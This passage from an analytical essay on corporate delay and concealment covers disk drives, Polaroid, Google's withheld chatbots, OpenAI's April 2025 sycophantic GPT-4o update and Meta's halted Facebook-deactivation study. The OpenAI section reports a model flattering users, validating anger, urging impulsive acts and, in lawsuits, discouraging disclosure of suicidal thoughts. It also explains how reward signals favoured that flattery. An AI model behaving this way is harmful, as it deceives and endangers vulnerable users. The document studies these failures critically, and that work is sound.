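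Blindness could still affect Igami's results indirectly. If managers ignored the new drive because they did not understand it, their hesitation would tend to raise the model's estimate of their adoption cost. The 2013 estimates put that cost at 1.99 for incumbents and 4.60 for entrants, in the model's own units, so any such effect was smaller than the incumbents' advantages. But the entrants' cost included setting up a whole business, which they could sell for about 4.00. Igami was inclined to treat only the remaining 0.60 as the cost of innovation itself. On that reading, entrants may have been better than incumbents at developing the new drive, and the incumbents' advantage came from already being in the industry.

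Igami studied the two drive sizes that competed most directly, so cannibalisation was probably stronger there than when 8-inch drives went into minicomputers that had never used 14-inch ones. Christensen's explanation may fit such earlier changes better, and the 57 per cent should not be applied to the whole history of the industry or to other industries.

### What organisational blindness looks like

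Better evidence of blindness comes from the industry that makes aligners, the machines that hold a patterned mask in position over silicon while chipmakers use light to print circuits onto it. Rebecca Henderson found that this industry went through four waves of disruptive innovation, according to *The Other Disruption* (2017). Prices remained stable throughout, so cheap products were not moving up from the bottom of the market as they do in Christensen's examples. The waves changed how aligner makers put the machines together.

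In a 1990 article, Henderson and Kim Clark used the term architectural innovation for a new design that keeps most of a product's parts but changes how they affect each other. They distinguished between knowing about the parts and knowing how the parts work together. A company that has made the same kind of machine for years usually divides its engineers into groups that match the parts. Each group learns which questions to ask the others and which it can safely ignore. When the design changes in this way, the engineers may go on asking the old questions and not notice that anything important has changed.

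Their example was Kasper Instruments, a leading maker of contact aligners, in which the mask touches the silicon. A proximity aligner leaves a tiny gap between them, which protects the mask, but the mechanism controlling the gap has to be much more accurate. Kasper offered a machine with this feature from 1973, but its engineers thought of it as a contact aligner with an extra setting, and customers rarely used it that way. When Canon brought out a successful proximity aligner, Kasper's engineers examined it and decided it was a copy of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

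A tight budget or fear of losing existing sales wouldn't make engineers misunderstand a competitor's machine in front of them. Kasper had also put the new feature on sale. In a later study of the industry, Henderson found that when a design changed radically, established firms got much less out of their research than entrants did. The established drive makers, by contrast, had built small drives that performed as well as the entrants' models, and Christensen found that they had led the industry in the architectural changes their customers wanted. A new architecture can therefore confuse an established firm, but it doesn't always.

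Polaroid's managers understood digital imaging but misjudged how a company could make money from it. Mary Tripsas and Giovanni Gavetti described the case in a 2000 article, *Capabilities, Cognition, and Inertia*. Like Kodak, Polaroid sold cameras cheaply and made its profits on film, in its case instant film. It began working on electronic imaging in the early 1980s, and by 1989 it was spending 42 per cent of its research budget on digital imaging. By 1992 its engineers had a working prototype camera with more than a million pixels. Polaroid did not bring out a digital camera until 1996, when dozens of other companies were already selling them.

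Tripsas and Gavetti trace the delay to what senior managers believed. They were convinced that the profit in photography came from film, not cameras, and that customers wanted a printed picture. Both beliefs had been correct for decades. The managers also believed that expensive long-term research would eventually pay off, as it had with instant film, so they spent heavily on digital technology. But their beliefs about film and prints made it difficult to turn that research into a product.

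Cannibalisation could also explain this, since a digital camera uses no film. So could Christensen's theory, because Polaroid earned much lower margins on cameras than on film. The strongest evidence for blindness is that managers hired from outside for the digital work disagreed with those who had spent their careers selling instant film. The newcomers wanted to sell the camera without waiting for a way to make money on prints, even though they had the same film sales to protect. They also had more to gain personally if the digital business grew, so their disagreement does not prove that the senior managers were blind, but it is hard to explain if everyone at Polaroid was making the same calculation about film.

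## Google's unreleased chatbots, 2020 to 2023

Polaroid had a working digital camera by 1992 but sold none until 1996. Google was similarly slow with chatbots. Its researchers publicly described one in January 2020, but the company did not open a chatbot to the general public until March 2023. By then OpenAI, a much smaller company, had offered ChatGPT for nearly four months, using a technology that Google had invented.

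Some people think Google held back its chatbots because it was afraid of embarrassing itself. Others think it was protecting its income from search advertising, or was too badly organised to turn research into a product. Some evidence supports each explanation, but nearly every witness has had an interest in the account they gave.

### From the transformer to Bard

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, a neural network design that made it much easier to build powerful language models. The design was open to anyone, and OpenAI used it. About a year later Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google-owned YouTube, started building a chatbot as a side project. The fullest account of what happened next is *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal investigation from March 2023 that Fox Business reprinted.

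Google's *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) describes De Freitas's chatbot, Meena, and prints samples of its conversation beside those of older chatbots. In one, a speaker tells a friend that he always picks "Kiss From A Rose" at karaoke but doesn't have the voice for it, and Meena replies that this is not how to spell "Every Breath You Take".

The team that built Meena wanted to release it, even if only to a limited group, as OpenAI had done with its language model GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, said Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Google had adopted those principles in 2018, after employees protested about its work for the US military.

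Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, then joined the project. The team renamed the chatbot LaMDA and gave it more data and computing power. At Google's annual conference in May 2021, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of LaMDA answering questions as if it were Pluto or a paper aeroplane. De Freitas and Shazeer also wanted to put LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team ran experiments, but executives would not approve a public demonstration. Pichai personally asked the two men to stay but did not promise to release their chatbot. They left in late 2021 and founded a start-up, Character Technologies, which launched its own chatbots the following year.

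Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had concluded that LaMDA was sentient. He said the company changed its mind because his claim was causing controversy inside Google. Google fired him that year for publishing his conversations with LaMDA. Nobody else has publicly confirmed his account, which gives him a large part in the decision.

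OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late November 2022. Google's managers declared a "code red" and Pichai moved several teams onto AI products, according to a New York Times report cited in City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. On 6 February 2023 Pichai announced Bard, which would run on a lightweight version of LaMDA (AIwire, 2023). Google opened Bard to the public in March.

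### Fear of errors and embarrassment

Google had good reason to worry about what a chatbot would say. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot called Tay after users goaded it into supporting Hitler, and some of Google's staff feared a repeat. *LaMDA* (2022) reports that making LaMDA larger improved the quality of its conversation but did less for its safety and accuracy, so the researchers tried filtering its replies and letting it consult outside sources, such as a search system and a calculator. The team had been pushing for a release, so it had no reason to exaggerate the chatbot's flaws.

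Executives gave the same explanation to their own staff. At a meeting in December 2022, an employee asked whether ChatGPT was a missed opportunity for Google. Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that Google faced more "reputational risk" from wrong answers and had to move "more conservatively than a small startup", according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. 9to5Google (2022) reported that Dean also acknowledged that chat met a need people seemed to have. He was defending a decision that many in his audience thought was a mistake, and he may have expected his remarks to leak.

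Google's co-founder Sergey Brin later told an audience at Stanford that the company had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things", according to the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025). He called this a mistake, which makes the admission more believable. But admitting to timidity is much less damaging than admitting to protecting a monopoly, and Google was still in court over its monopoly when he spoke.

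Pichai defended the delay in October 2025. He said Google might have launched its chatbot "a few months down the line", but that in 2022 it still had too many problems for people to accept it from Google, according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. He also said ChatGPT's launch had excited him because he "knew the window had shifted". If he meant that the public had become more forgiving of chatbots' mistakes, that would explain why Google released in March 2023 what it had considered too risky in 2021. Google said at the time that it wanted testers to have Bard, even if it was imperfect, because there was so much excitement.

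The embarrassments executives had feared did happen. Google's preview of Bard contained factual errors, and Mollman (2023) described the demonstration as "demoralizing" for staff. A year later, Brin admitted that Google had "definitely messed up" how its Gemini model depicted race in generated pictures, according to Fortune's *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’* (2024).

Fear of embarrassment does not fully explain why Google held the chatbot back. De Freitas and Shazeer had also asked Google to let outside researchers use it, and Google refused. A small group of researchers could have done far less damage to Google's reputation than millions of Assistant users. They might still have leaked offensive replies to the press, but OpenAI had similar worries about GPT-2 and gave researchers a version anyway.

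### Protecting search advertising

Google sells most of its search advertisements by auction and charges the advertiser for each click. A chatbot that answers a question in one paragraph gives people less reason to click on anything. Search advertising brought in most of the nearly $283 billion in revenue that Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported for 2022. Google therefore faced a large replacement effect, since a chatbot that reduced its search revenue by even one per cent would have cost it at least $1.4 billion a year.

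The US Department of Justice made a version of this argument when it sued Google for monopolising search. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) reports that the department's lawyers claimed Google was far ahead in generative AI and held it back for fear of losing its monopoly. They cited how quickly Google produced Bard once Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had added similar technology to its search engine, Bing. The government needed to show that Google had harmed consumers, and delaying a useful technology would count as harm. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, testified that releasing the technology earlier was "not quite yet responsible" because of its errors and toxic output, though almost any other explanation would have helped the government's case.

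The speed of Bard's release doesn't show whether Google had held back its chatbots to protect its reputation or its search advertising. Google would have hurried in either case. ChatGPT reduced the risk to Google's reputation by getting the public used to chatbots that make mistakes, and holding back a chatbot no longer protected search advertising because people could now take their questions elsewhere.

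Google's actions after the rush began are better evidence. At a staff meeting in March 2023, executives presented Bard as a companion rather than a search tool. In October 2023, Google was offering AI answers in search in only three countries, to users who had opted in. Google may have held back AI in search to protect its main source of income, or because it thought the answers were unreliable.

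The Wall Street Journal's sources said executives feared that public demonstrations could damage Google's reputation and its search advertising business. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* summarised this as a fear that releasing the chatbot could hurt search advertising, which makes it sound like shelving. A chatbot could hurt that business by embarrassing Google so badly that people stopped trusting its search engine, or by working so well that they stopped needing one. Only a decision made for fear of the chatbot's success would be shelving, and the controversies that the Journal's sources mentioned, such as Lemoine's claim, point to fear of embarrassment.

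In *Plaintiffs’ Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024), the U.S. Department of Justice argued that generative AI was not a reasonable substitute for a search engine, because it needed to show that Google had no real competition in search. If that was right, a chatbot would have taken relatively few searches from Google in 2021. This makes the government's claim that Google held back its chatbots to protect search look weaker, though both claims can be true, since a product can take some business from another without replacing it.

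The filing also contains a subtler argument, that Google had little reason to hurry. Google paid $26 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on browsers and smartphones. The government's expert, the economist Michael Whinston, testified that these contracts made innovation less rewarding for Google as well as for its rivals, because improving its search engine would win it less extra traffic than in a competitive market. The judge, Amit Mehta, found that Google's research had shown it could make its search results worse without losing revenue, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*. A company in that position might leave a good chatbot in the laboratory out of neglect, even if it wasn't worried about losing advertising.

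In August 2024 Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly through the default contracts. But he wrote that the evidence of Google leaving "innovative technologies on the shelf" was "sparse", in a passage quoted by AEI, a free-market think tank generally sceptical of such lawsuits. He was discussing Google's innovation in general. Still, the government had spent years obtaining Google's documents and would surely have shown him any memo that proposed delaying LaMDA to protect search. The lack of such a memo is weaker evidence that Google had no such plan because the government also accused it of setting staff chats to delete automatically and training employees to keep emails away from investigators.

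### Turning research into a product

Shazeer told an interviewer that he and De Freitas decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup". He was promoting his new company at the time, but LaMDA's history supports his account. A side project had grown into one of the most advanced chatbots in the world, and three years later Google still had not put it in a product. Google's spokesman said the chatbot had been through many reviews, which had barred it from wider release for various reasons. Each reviewer could reasonably reject a chatbot that sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. De Freitas and Shazeer could ask for another review, but they had no authority to decide that the benefits justified the risk.

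The drug companies that Kapoor and Klueter studied had a similar problem with gene therapy, where research went ahead until a manager had to commit to a product. Brin said that in the early days of Google's neural networks he told Dean, "you do whatever you want", and trusted him to get on with it. That freedom helps researchers invent things, but it makes nobody responsible for selling them.

Brin also said that Google "underinvested" after publishing the transformer, and did not necessarily pay for the computing power to build larger versions. This is the clearest admission of neglect, because a company that only feared embarrassment could still have kept building larger models in private. Pichai, however, says Google was investing at every level, from its own chips to its research laboratories. Brin's account is more credible because it is less flattering to Google, though he was semi-retired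 for part of this period and so was partly criticising other people's decisions.

Organisational blindness is a less convincing explanation. Pichai presented LaMDA publicly in 2021 and tried to keep its inventors, so he clearly understood its importance. According to Elizabeth Reid, a vice-president of search, Google had also been running internal demonstrations of search products with generated answers since early 2022. Executives may have shared a narrower belief that people would keep wanting a list of links, much as Polaroid's managers believed customers wanted prints. Raghavan told the court in 2023 that people had come to expect magic from language models and that "the magic isn't quite there yet". But he was a defence witness, and it helped Google's case to play down the technology.

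Pichai later merged Google's two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and set them to work on Gemini, the model that replaced LaMDA. The merger suggests he thought having two separate laboratories was part of the problem.

### What companies without Google's search business did

OpenAI had no search business to protect and much less of a reputation to lose, so its launch of ChatGPT fits both the idea that Google held back for fear of embarrassment and the idea that it was protecting its advertising. Character was an even closer comparison because De Freitas and Shazeer took their ideas from Google and released chatbots within about a year of leaving. However, their chatbots played characters such as Socrates, and users would have been less upset by an invented fact from a pretend Socrates than by one from Google.

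OpenAI had no old product to defend, but it initially held back GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the model to generate deceptive or abusive text. Google was refusing to release Meena at about the same time, for similar reasons. OpenAI later took the risk with a better model, while Google kept refusing.

Microsoft is a useful comparison because it was a large company with a reputation to protect but a small share of the search market. It put OpenAI's technology into Bing in February 2023 and had to restrict it almost immediately, after users reported disturbing conversations. Its willingness to take that risk is some evidence that search income made Google more cautious. But Microsoft acted after ChatGPT had proved popular. It also expected to use the technology in its workplace software, where the benefits were clearer than they were for Google, as Fortune (2023) noted.

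Google's reputation came from its old business. Hundreds of millions of people trusted its answers because its search engine had been good for twenty years. An entrant would have behaved differently partly because it had no such trust to lose. This reason is separate from the replacement effect.

### What Google kept back

Google did not let the public use LaMDA, but it did not hide the chatbot's existence. It published papers on the transformer, Meena and LaMDA, and demonstrated LaMDA on stage. In November 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, the Google research executive Zoubin Ghahramani said it was "a little bit annoying sometimes" to see the excitement about other companies' AI products when Google had developed much of the technology, according to MarketBeat (2023). A company that wanted to suppress chatbots would not have given its competitors the design. Google's managers may not have foreseen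 in 2017 what others would build with the transformer, so publishing it is weak evidence of their motives by 2021. But by then Google could delay its own chatbot without being able to stop other companies from building theirs.

The case of Timnit Gebru is closer to concealment, because it concerned findings about harm. Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at Google, said the company fired her in late 2020 for refusing to retract a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA and for complaining to colleagues about it. Google said it had not fired her and that the research was not rigorous enough. The paper came out the following year anyway, so Google did not keep its contents secret. But if Gebru was right about Google's motive, the company was trying to avoid criticism of a technology that it was also refusing to release because of its dangers.

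The evidence best supports a mix of caution and neglect. Google refused to release its chatbot mainly because it feared what the chatbot would say, and it failed to give the work enough computing power or a manager with the authority to launch it. The wish to protect search advertising may have made those refusals easier, but no internal document or witness has shown that it caused them.

### Google's recovery

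Google has since caught up. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Alphabet was worth $3.9 trillion and was "back on offense", with Brin programming and co-founder Larry Page advising on strategy. Much of that account comes from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and has an interest in praising the recovery. Praise also came from outside the company. *I'm not going back* (Smith, 2025) reports that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, had used ChatGPT every day for three years and gave it up after two hours with Gemini 3.

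The recovery shows that the delay was not fatal and that Google had kept most of what it needed to compete. Brin mentioned its research, its enormous data centres and its own chips, which go back about twelve years. Kodak also had excellent research and many patents, but phones destroyed most of the market for its digital cameras.

However, the recovery is little evidence of why Google delayed, because its chips and data centres would have been just as useful afterwards if executives had held LaMDA back to protect advertising. Nor does it prove that the caution was wise. If Google had launched in 2021, it might have led the market from the start, or it might have had a failure like Tay's. Google eventually released its chatbots without solving the problem it had given as its reason for waiting, which was that they make mistakes. In November 2025 Pichai was still telling users not to "blindly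 trust everything they say", according to Tubefilter (2025).

If Google had collapsed in 2024, LaMDA would now be as famous as Sasson's digital camera at Kodak, and many people would be sure that executives had suppressed it to protect the search business.

ChatGPT's success helped Google in court. In September 2025 Mehta refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser, saying that "GenAI changed the course of this case", according to MLex. The government had accused Google of holding back chatbots to protect its monopoly, but competition from other companies' chatbots became a reason to let it keep Chrome.

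## OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

Google's reviewers kept its chatbot from the public for years because of what it might say. In April 2025 some of OpenAI's testers had a vaguer worry about a new version of ChatGPT. OpenAI released it anyway because users in a trial had liked it, then withdrew it within days.

The update made GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a model whose answers exploit the quirks of the people rating them, so that they look better without being better. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI acknowledged that the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. These effects are more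 serious than flattery if the user is unwell.

### How training rewarded flattery

OpenAI gave two public explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published three days later, is much more detailed.

In the last stage of training, the model writes several answers to a prompt. OpenAI scores each answer using "reward signals", which measure things such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. It then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

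The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. A user describes a hopeless business plan, and the model writes a frank reply and a flattering one. The frank reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on users' ratings, while the flattering one scores 5 and 9. If one change gives users' ratings a fifth of the weight, the frank reply scores higher overall, 7.2 to 5.8. If a second change raises that share to two fifths, the flattering reply scores higher, 6.6 to 6.4. Either change alone would leave the frank reply ahead, so a company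 could test each separately and miss the problem.

OpenAI has not published its real weights, so outsiders cannot check its explanation. It is plausible, though, and not especially flattering to the company.

### What the tests measured

Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it on sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users but also covered subjects such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users', and those who got it seemed to like it.

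Finally, experienced staff talked to the model, an exercise OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the problem in GPT-4o for a while and its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, discouraged it. The A/B test did not fill this gap because it measured whether users were pleased. Flattery tends to please people, so the good result was partly caused by the sycophancy itself. Seagate's managers had also trusted their customers when they cancelled the smaller disk drive, but those customers knew what they were being offered, whereas someone who has just heard that his business plan is brilliant may not realise that he has been flattered.

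OpenAI says it had to choose between the testers' subjective reservations about the update and the positive results of its other tests. It launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was putting automated tests and A/B tests ahead of the testers' vibe checks.

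### The press account of the warning

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some speaking with the company's permission and others anonymously. The newspaper was suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to read its reporting with some care, but OpenAI's own account matches much of what the reporters found.

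The update reportedly also had a commercial motive. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had introduced detailed statistics on how often people used it, and by April 2025 the daily and weekly return rates had become important measures. Engineers made many candidate versions of the update. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH, and four employees said that users were also more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's public account mentions "usage patterns" among the things it measured, but not the daily return rate.

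OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, defended the return rate as a measure, telling Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people come back to ChatGPT because they find it useful. That is reasonable for most products, but people also return to a friend who always takes their side, and the return rate doesn't show whether they came back for usefulness or for agreement.

According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The team thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users with over-the-top language.

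Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy among themselves but reported only that the model felt off. The reporters describe the channel before they describe the launch, but they do not date it. If people in the channel called HH sycophantic before 25 April, OpenAI's public account understated the warning.

In March, Sam Altman, the chief executive, had also received several puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. He asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of distress at the time, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation.

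### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The restored version, known internally as GG, dated from late March. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. In its public accounts, the company described GG as more balanced, which was presumably true compared with HH, but a user who read only those accounts would not have learned that Altman thought GG was too sycophantic as well.

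Keeping GG is harder to excuse than launching HH, because by then OpenAI knew what the fault was and its chief executive had publicly acknowledged it. Yet the company again gave more weight to improvements it could measure.

### What the lawsuits allege

Most users had HH for only about three days, so few of the injuries that plaintiffs attribute to ChatGPT can be traced to that update. The lawsuits mostly concern GPT-4o over the whole period it was available.

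The best-known case is Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025, before the update, and died in April. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued in August, and OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) reported that the lawsuit would put chatbot sycophancy before a jury.

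In November 2025 lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese website that records companies' misconduct, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints. The allegation appears to be about the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, not the April 2025 update. If so, it isn't evidence that employees warned OpenAI about the update in those terms.

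In a later lawsuit, a Californian woman alleges that GPT-4o reinforced her former partner's delusions while he stalked her. She also claims that OpenAI flagged his account as a threat and that an employee restored it the next day, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*. In another, the parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026, allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her medication and urged her not to tell her doctors. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

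Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, claiming that it deliberately made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then misled them about its safety. In Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replies that it has built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that no court has established the states' allegations.

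Courts can release records that OpenAI would prefer to keep private. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California refused to seal most of a user's ChatGPT conversations in separate lawsuits over a school shooting in British Columbia. Such conversations show what the chatbot told a user, but not why managers released an update. On that question, OpenAI's own account and the employees' interviews remain better evidence than the complaints.

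### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give its testers' judgement more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

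In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model, which was less validating. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the charity Common Sense Media compared the two models that October and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also found that GPT-5 responded significantly better in simulated crises. OpenAI's sample of conversations after GPT-5's release suggested that 0.07 per cent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure does not measure sycophancy, and many of those people may have been ill before they used ChatGPT.

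Some users missed the flattery. OpenAI let people choose a friendlier personality, and in October 2025 Turley told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he declared a "Code Orange", and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. The pressure that had favoured HH therefore remained.

OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app on 13 February 2026, when 0.1 per cent of users still chose it every day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Other reports put ChatGPT's daily users in the hundreds of millions, which would make the number several times larger.

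Anthropic, a rival developer, has published a more direct measurement. In April 2026 it reported on a million randomly chosen conversations with its chatbot, Claude, which had agreed too readily with the user in one in four of those about relationships, according to Ámbito's *Cerca del 15% de los chats de ChatGPT piden consejos de vida*. Anthropic had been testing for sycophancy since 2022, so testing does not cure the problem, but it does give managers a number they have to explain.

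OpenAI's comparable research became public only because an employee leaked an internal document to the New York Times. Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026) summarised the document that December. Users ask for life advice in about 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations, and nearly half of those are about conflicts with other people. OpenAI's researchers found that the advice could make matters worse, partly because ChatGPT answered before it had enough context and was confident about things nobody could know, such as whether a partner would love the user again.

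In September 2026 OpenAI introduced MentalHealthBench, a set of tests that more than 80 psychologists and psychiatrists helped to write. These tests, Anthropic's figure and the GPT-5 comparisons measure different things, so they cannot show which company's chatbot flatters its users least.

### Neglect, concealment or strategic ignorance

OpenAI's Model Behavior team suspected a problem with HH before the launch, whereas Liggett had counted tumours. Whoever approved the update knew at least that some testers thought it felt off. They launched it because the trial results were good, and probably also because those results pointed to more daily use.

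OpenAI kept very little back for long. It did not properly announce the update's changes, and its first explanation left out the testers. Its second, published a week after the launch and months before any of these lawsuits, described the testers' reservations and admitted overruling them. A company intent on concealment would be unlikely to have volunteered this. The leaked document on relationship advice is closer to concealment, because it records harm that users might have wanted to know about. But a firm need not publish every internal study, and there is no evidence yet that anyone decided to hide this one.

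Comparing OpenAI with a firm that has no old business doesn't help much here, because OpenAI was not protecting an old product from a new one. A start-up looking for users would have had just as much reason to launch a chatbot that people came back to. The useful comparison would be with a company that gained nothing from repeat visits.

This was therefore mainly a case of neglect through organisational blindness. OpenAI's procedure gave more weight to measurements than to opinions, and nobody had measured what the testers had noticed.

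The episode comes close to strategic ignorance because sycophancy was a known type of failure. A researcher had described it in 2021, and OpenAI's rules discouraged it. Gretchen Krueger, who used to work on policy research at OpenAI, says some of the harm from chatbots designed to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". But strategic ignorance requires a choice not to look. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was already working on sycophancy tests, and it had recently joined MIT in a month-long study of 981 people that found the worst outcomes among the heaviest users. A company avoiding bad news would not have paid for that study. The doctrine of wilful blindness would not apply either without evidence that OpenAI took deliberate steps to avoid an answer.

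A finished sycophancy test might not have stopped the release of HH either. At the time, OpenAI used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block launches, and it might have treated a sycophancy score the same way.

Some documents would change this assessment. A message from before 25 April telling the team to stop using the word "sycophancy", or to keep its concerns out of the release notes, would point to concealment. So would a measurement showing that GG was dangerous, if OpenAI had it while calling that version balanced. A rejected proposal for a sycophancy test would make this strategic ignorance if the reason was that a bad score might delay a popular update, but it would still be neglect if the engineers were only too busy. An instruction to launch despite the testers' doubts would add little, because OpenAI has admitted doing that.

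## Meta's halted study of what happens when people stop using Facebook

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released its April 2025 update, but Meta did test whether its product Facebook made people unhappy. In 2020 it had people stop using Facebook for a week, and they reported feeling better. Meta cancelled the rest of the research and did not publish the result.

Outsiders learned of the halted study in November 2025, when lawyers for American school districts suing Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and Google described it in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief asking a federal court in California to let the case go to trial. The lawyers wanted to make Meta look bad, and they quote its internal documents a few words at a time. Most of those documents were still not public eight months later, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried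 Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm*.

### Project Mercury

Meta's researchers designed the study, code-named Project Mercury, in late 2019. They planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, and to compare them with people who kept using them as usual. The survey firm Nielsen would help. The researchers would use surveys and records of what people did on the apps and on their phones to study political polarisation, news reading, well-being and everyday social contact.

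Meta's researchers chose at random who would stop using Facebook. If a survey finds that heavy users are lonelier, Facebook may have made them lonely, or loneliness may have led them to use it more. Random assignment should make those who stop and those who continue alike in other ways, so any later difference in mood must come from stopping, or from being asked to stop. The team called the study one of the company's first attempts to measure cause and effect, and thought its design was much better than those of outside researchers.

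Before the full study, Meta ran a pilot in which people gave up Facebook for a week. According to slides from September 2020, these people felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others. The plaintiffs' lawyers do not give the number of participants or the size of the improvements.

Meta then halted the project. The internal explanation was that participants' answers reflected "the existing media narrative around the company". Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, asked whether the media could account for the whole effect. Someone else at the company wrote that the Nielsen study did show a causal effect on social comparison. A Reuters report, reprinted in Dawn as *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025), says staff assured Clegg that the findings were valid, but the brief quotes only his question and, separately, the message about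 social comparison.

In the most widely quoted message, an employee wrote that if the results were bad, and Meta did not publish them and they leaked, it might look like cigarette companies that had kept their research to themselves. The lawyers do not date the message, and "if the results are bad" suggests that the employee may not have seen the results yet. It ends "I went…oh", as though the employee was repeating somebody else's remark. The message shows that staff had thought about not publishing and how it would look, but not that anybody ordered them to keep quiet.

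### Meta's reply

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. According to IBTimes UK, he wrote on X that the one-week result came from a pilot within a larger project and showed only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. Fast Company reports that he suggested Meta was disappointed because the researchers had failed to overcome "expectation effects", in which people's beliefs influence what they perceive.

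This is a serious objection. Drug trials give the comparison group a dummy pill so that both groups expect the same benefit, but people who stop using Facebook for a study know they have stopped. Suppose a woman who has read for years that Facebook makes people anxious gives it up for a week at a researcher's request, then answers a survey about how anxious she has been. She may remember the calm evenings better than the tense ones, give the answer she thinks the researcher wants, or actually feel calmer because she expected to. In each case her reported anxiety falls, even if Facebook never made her anxious.

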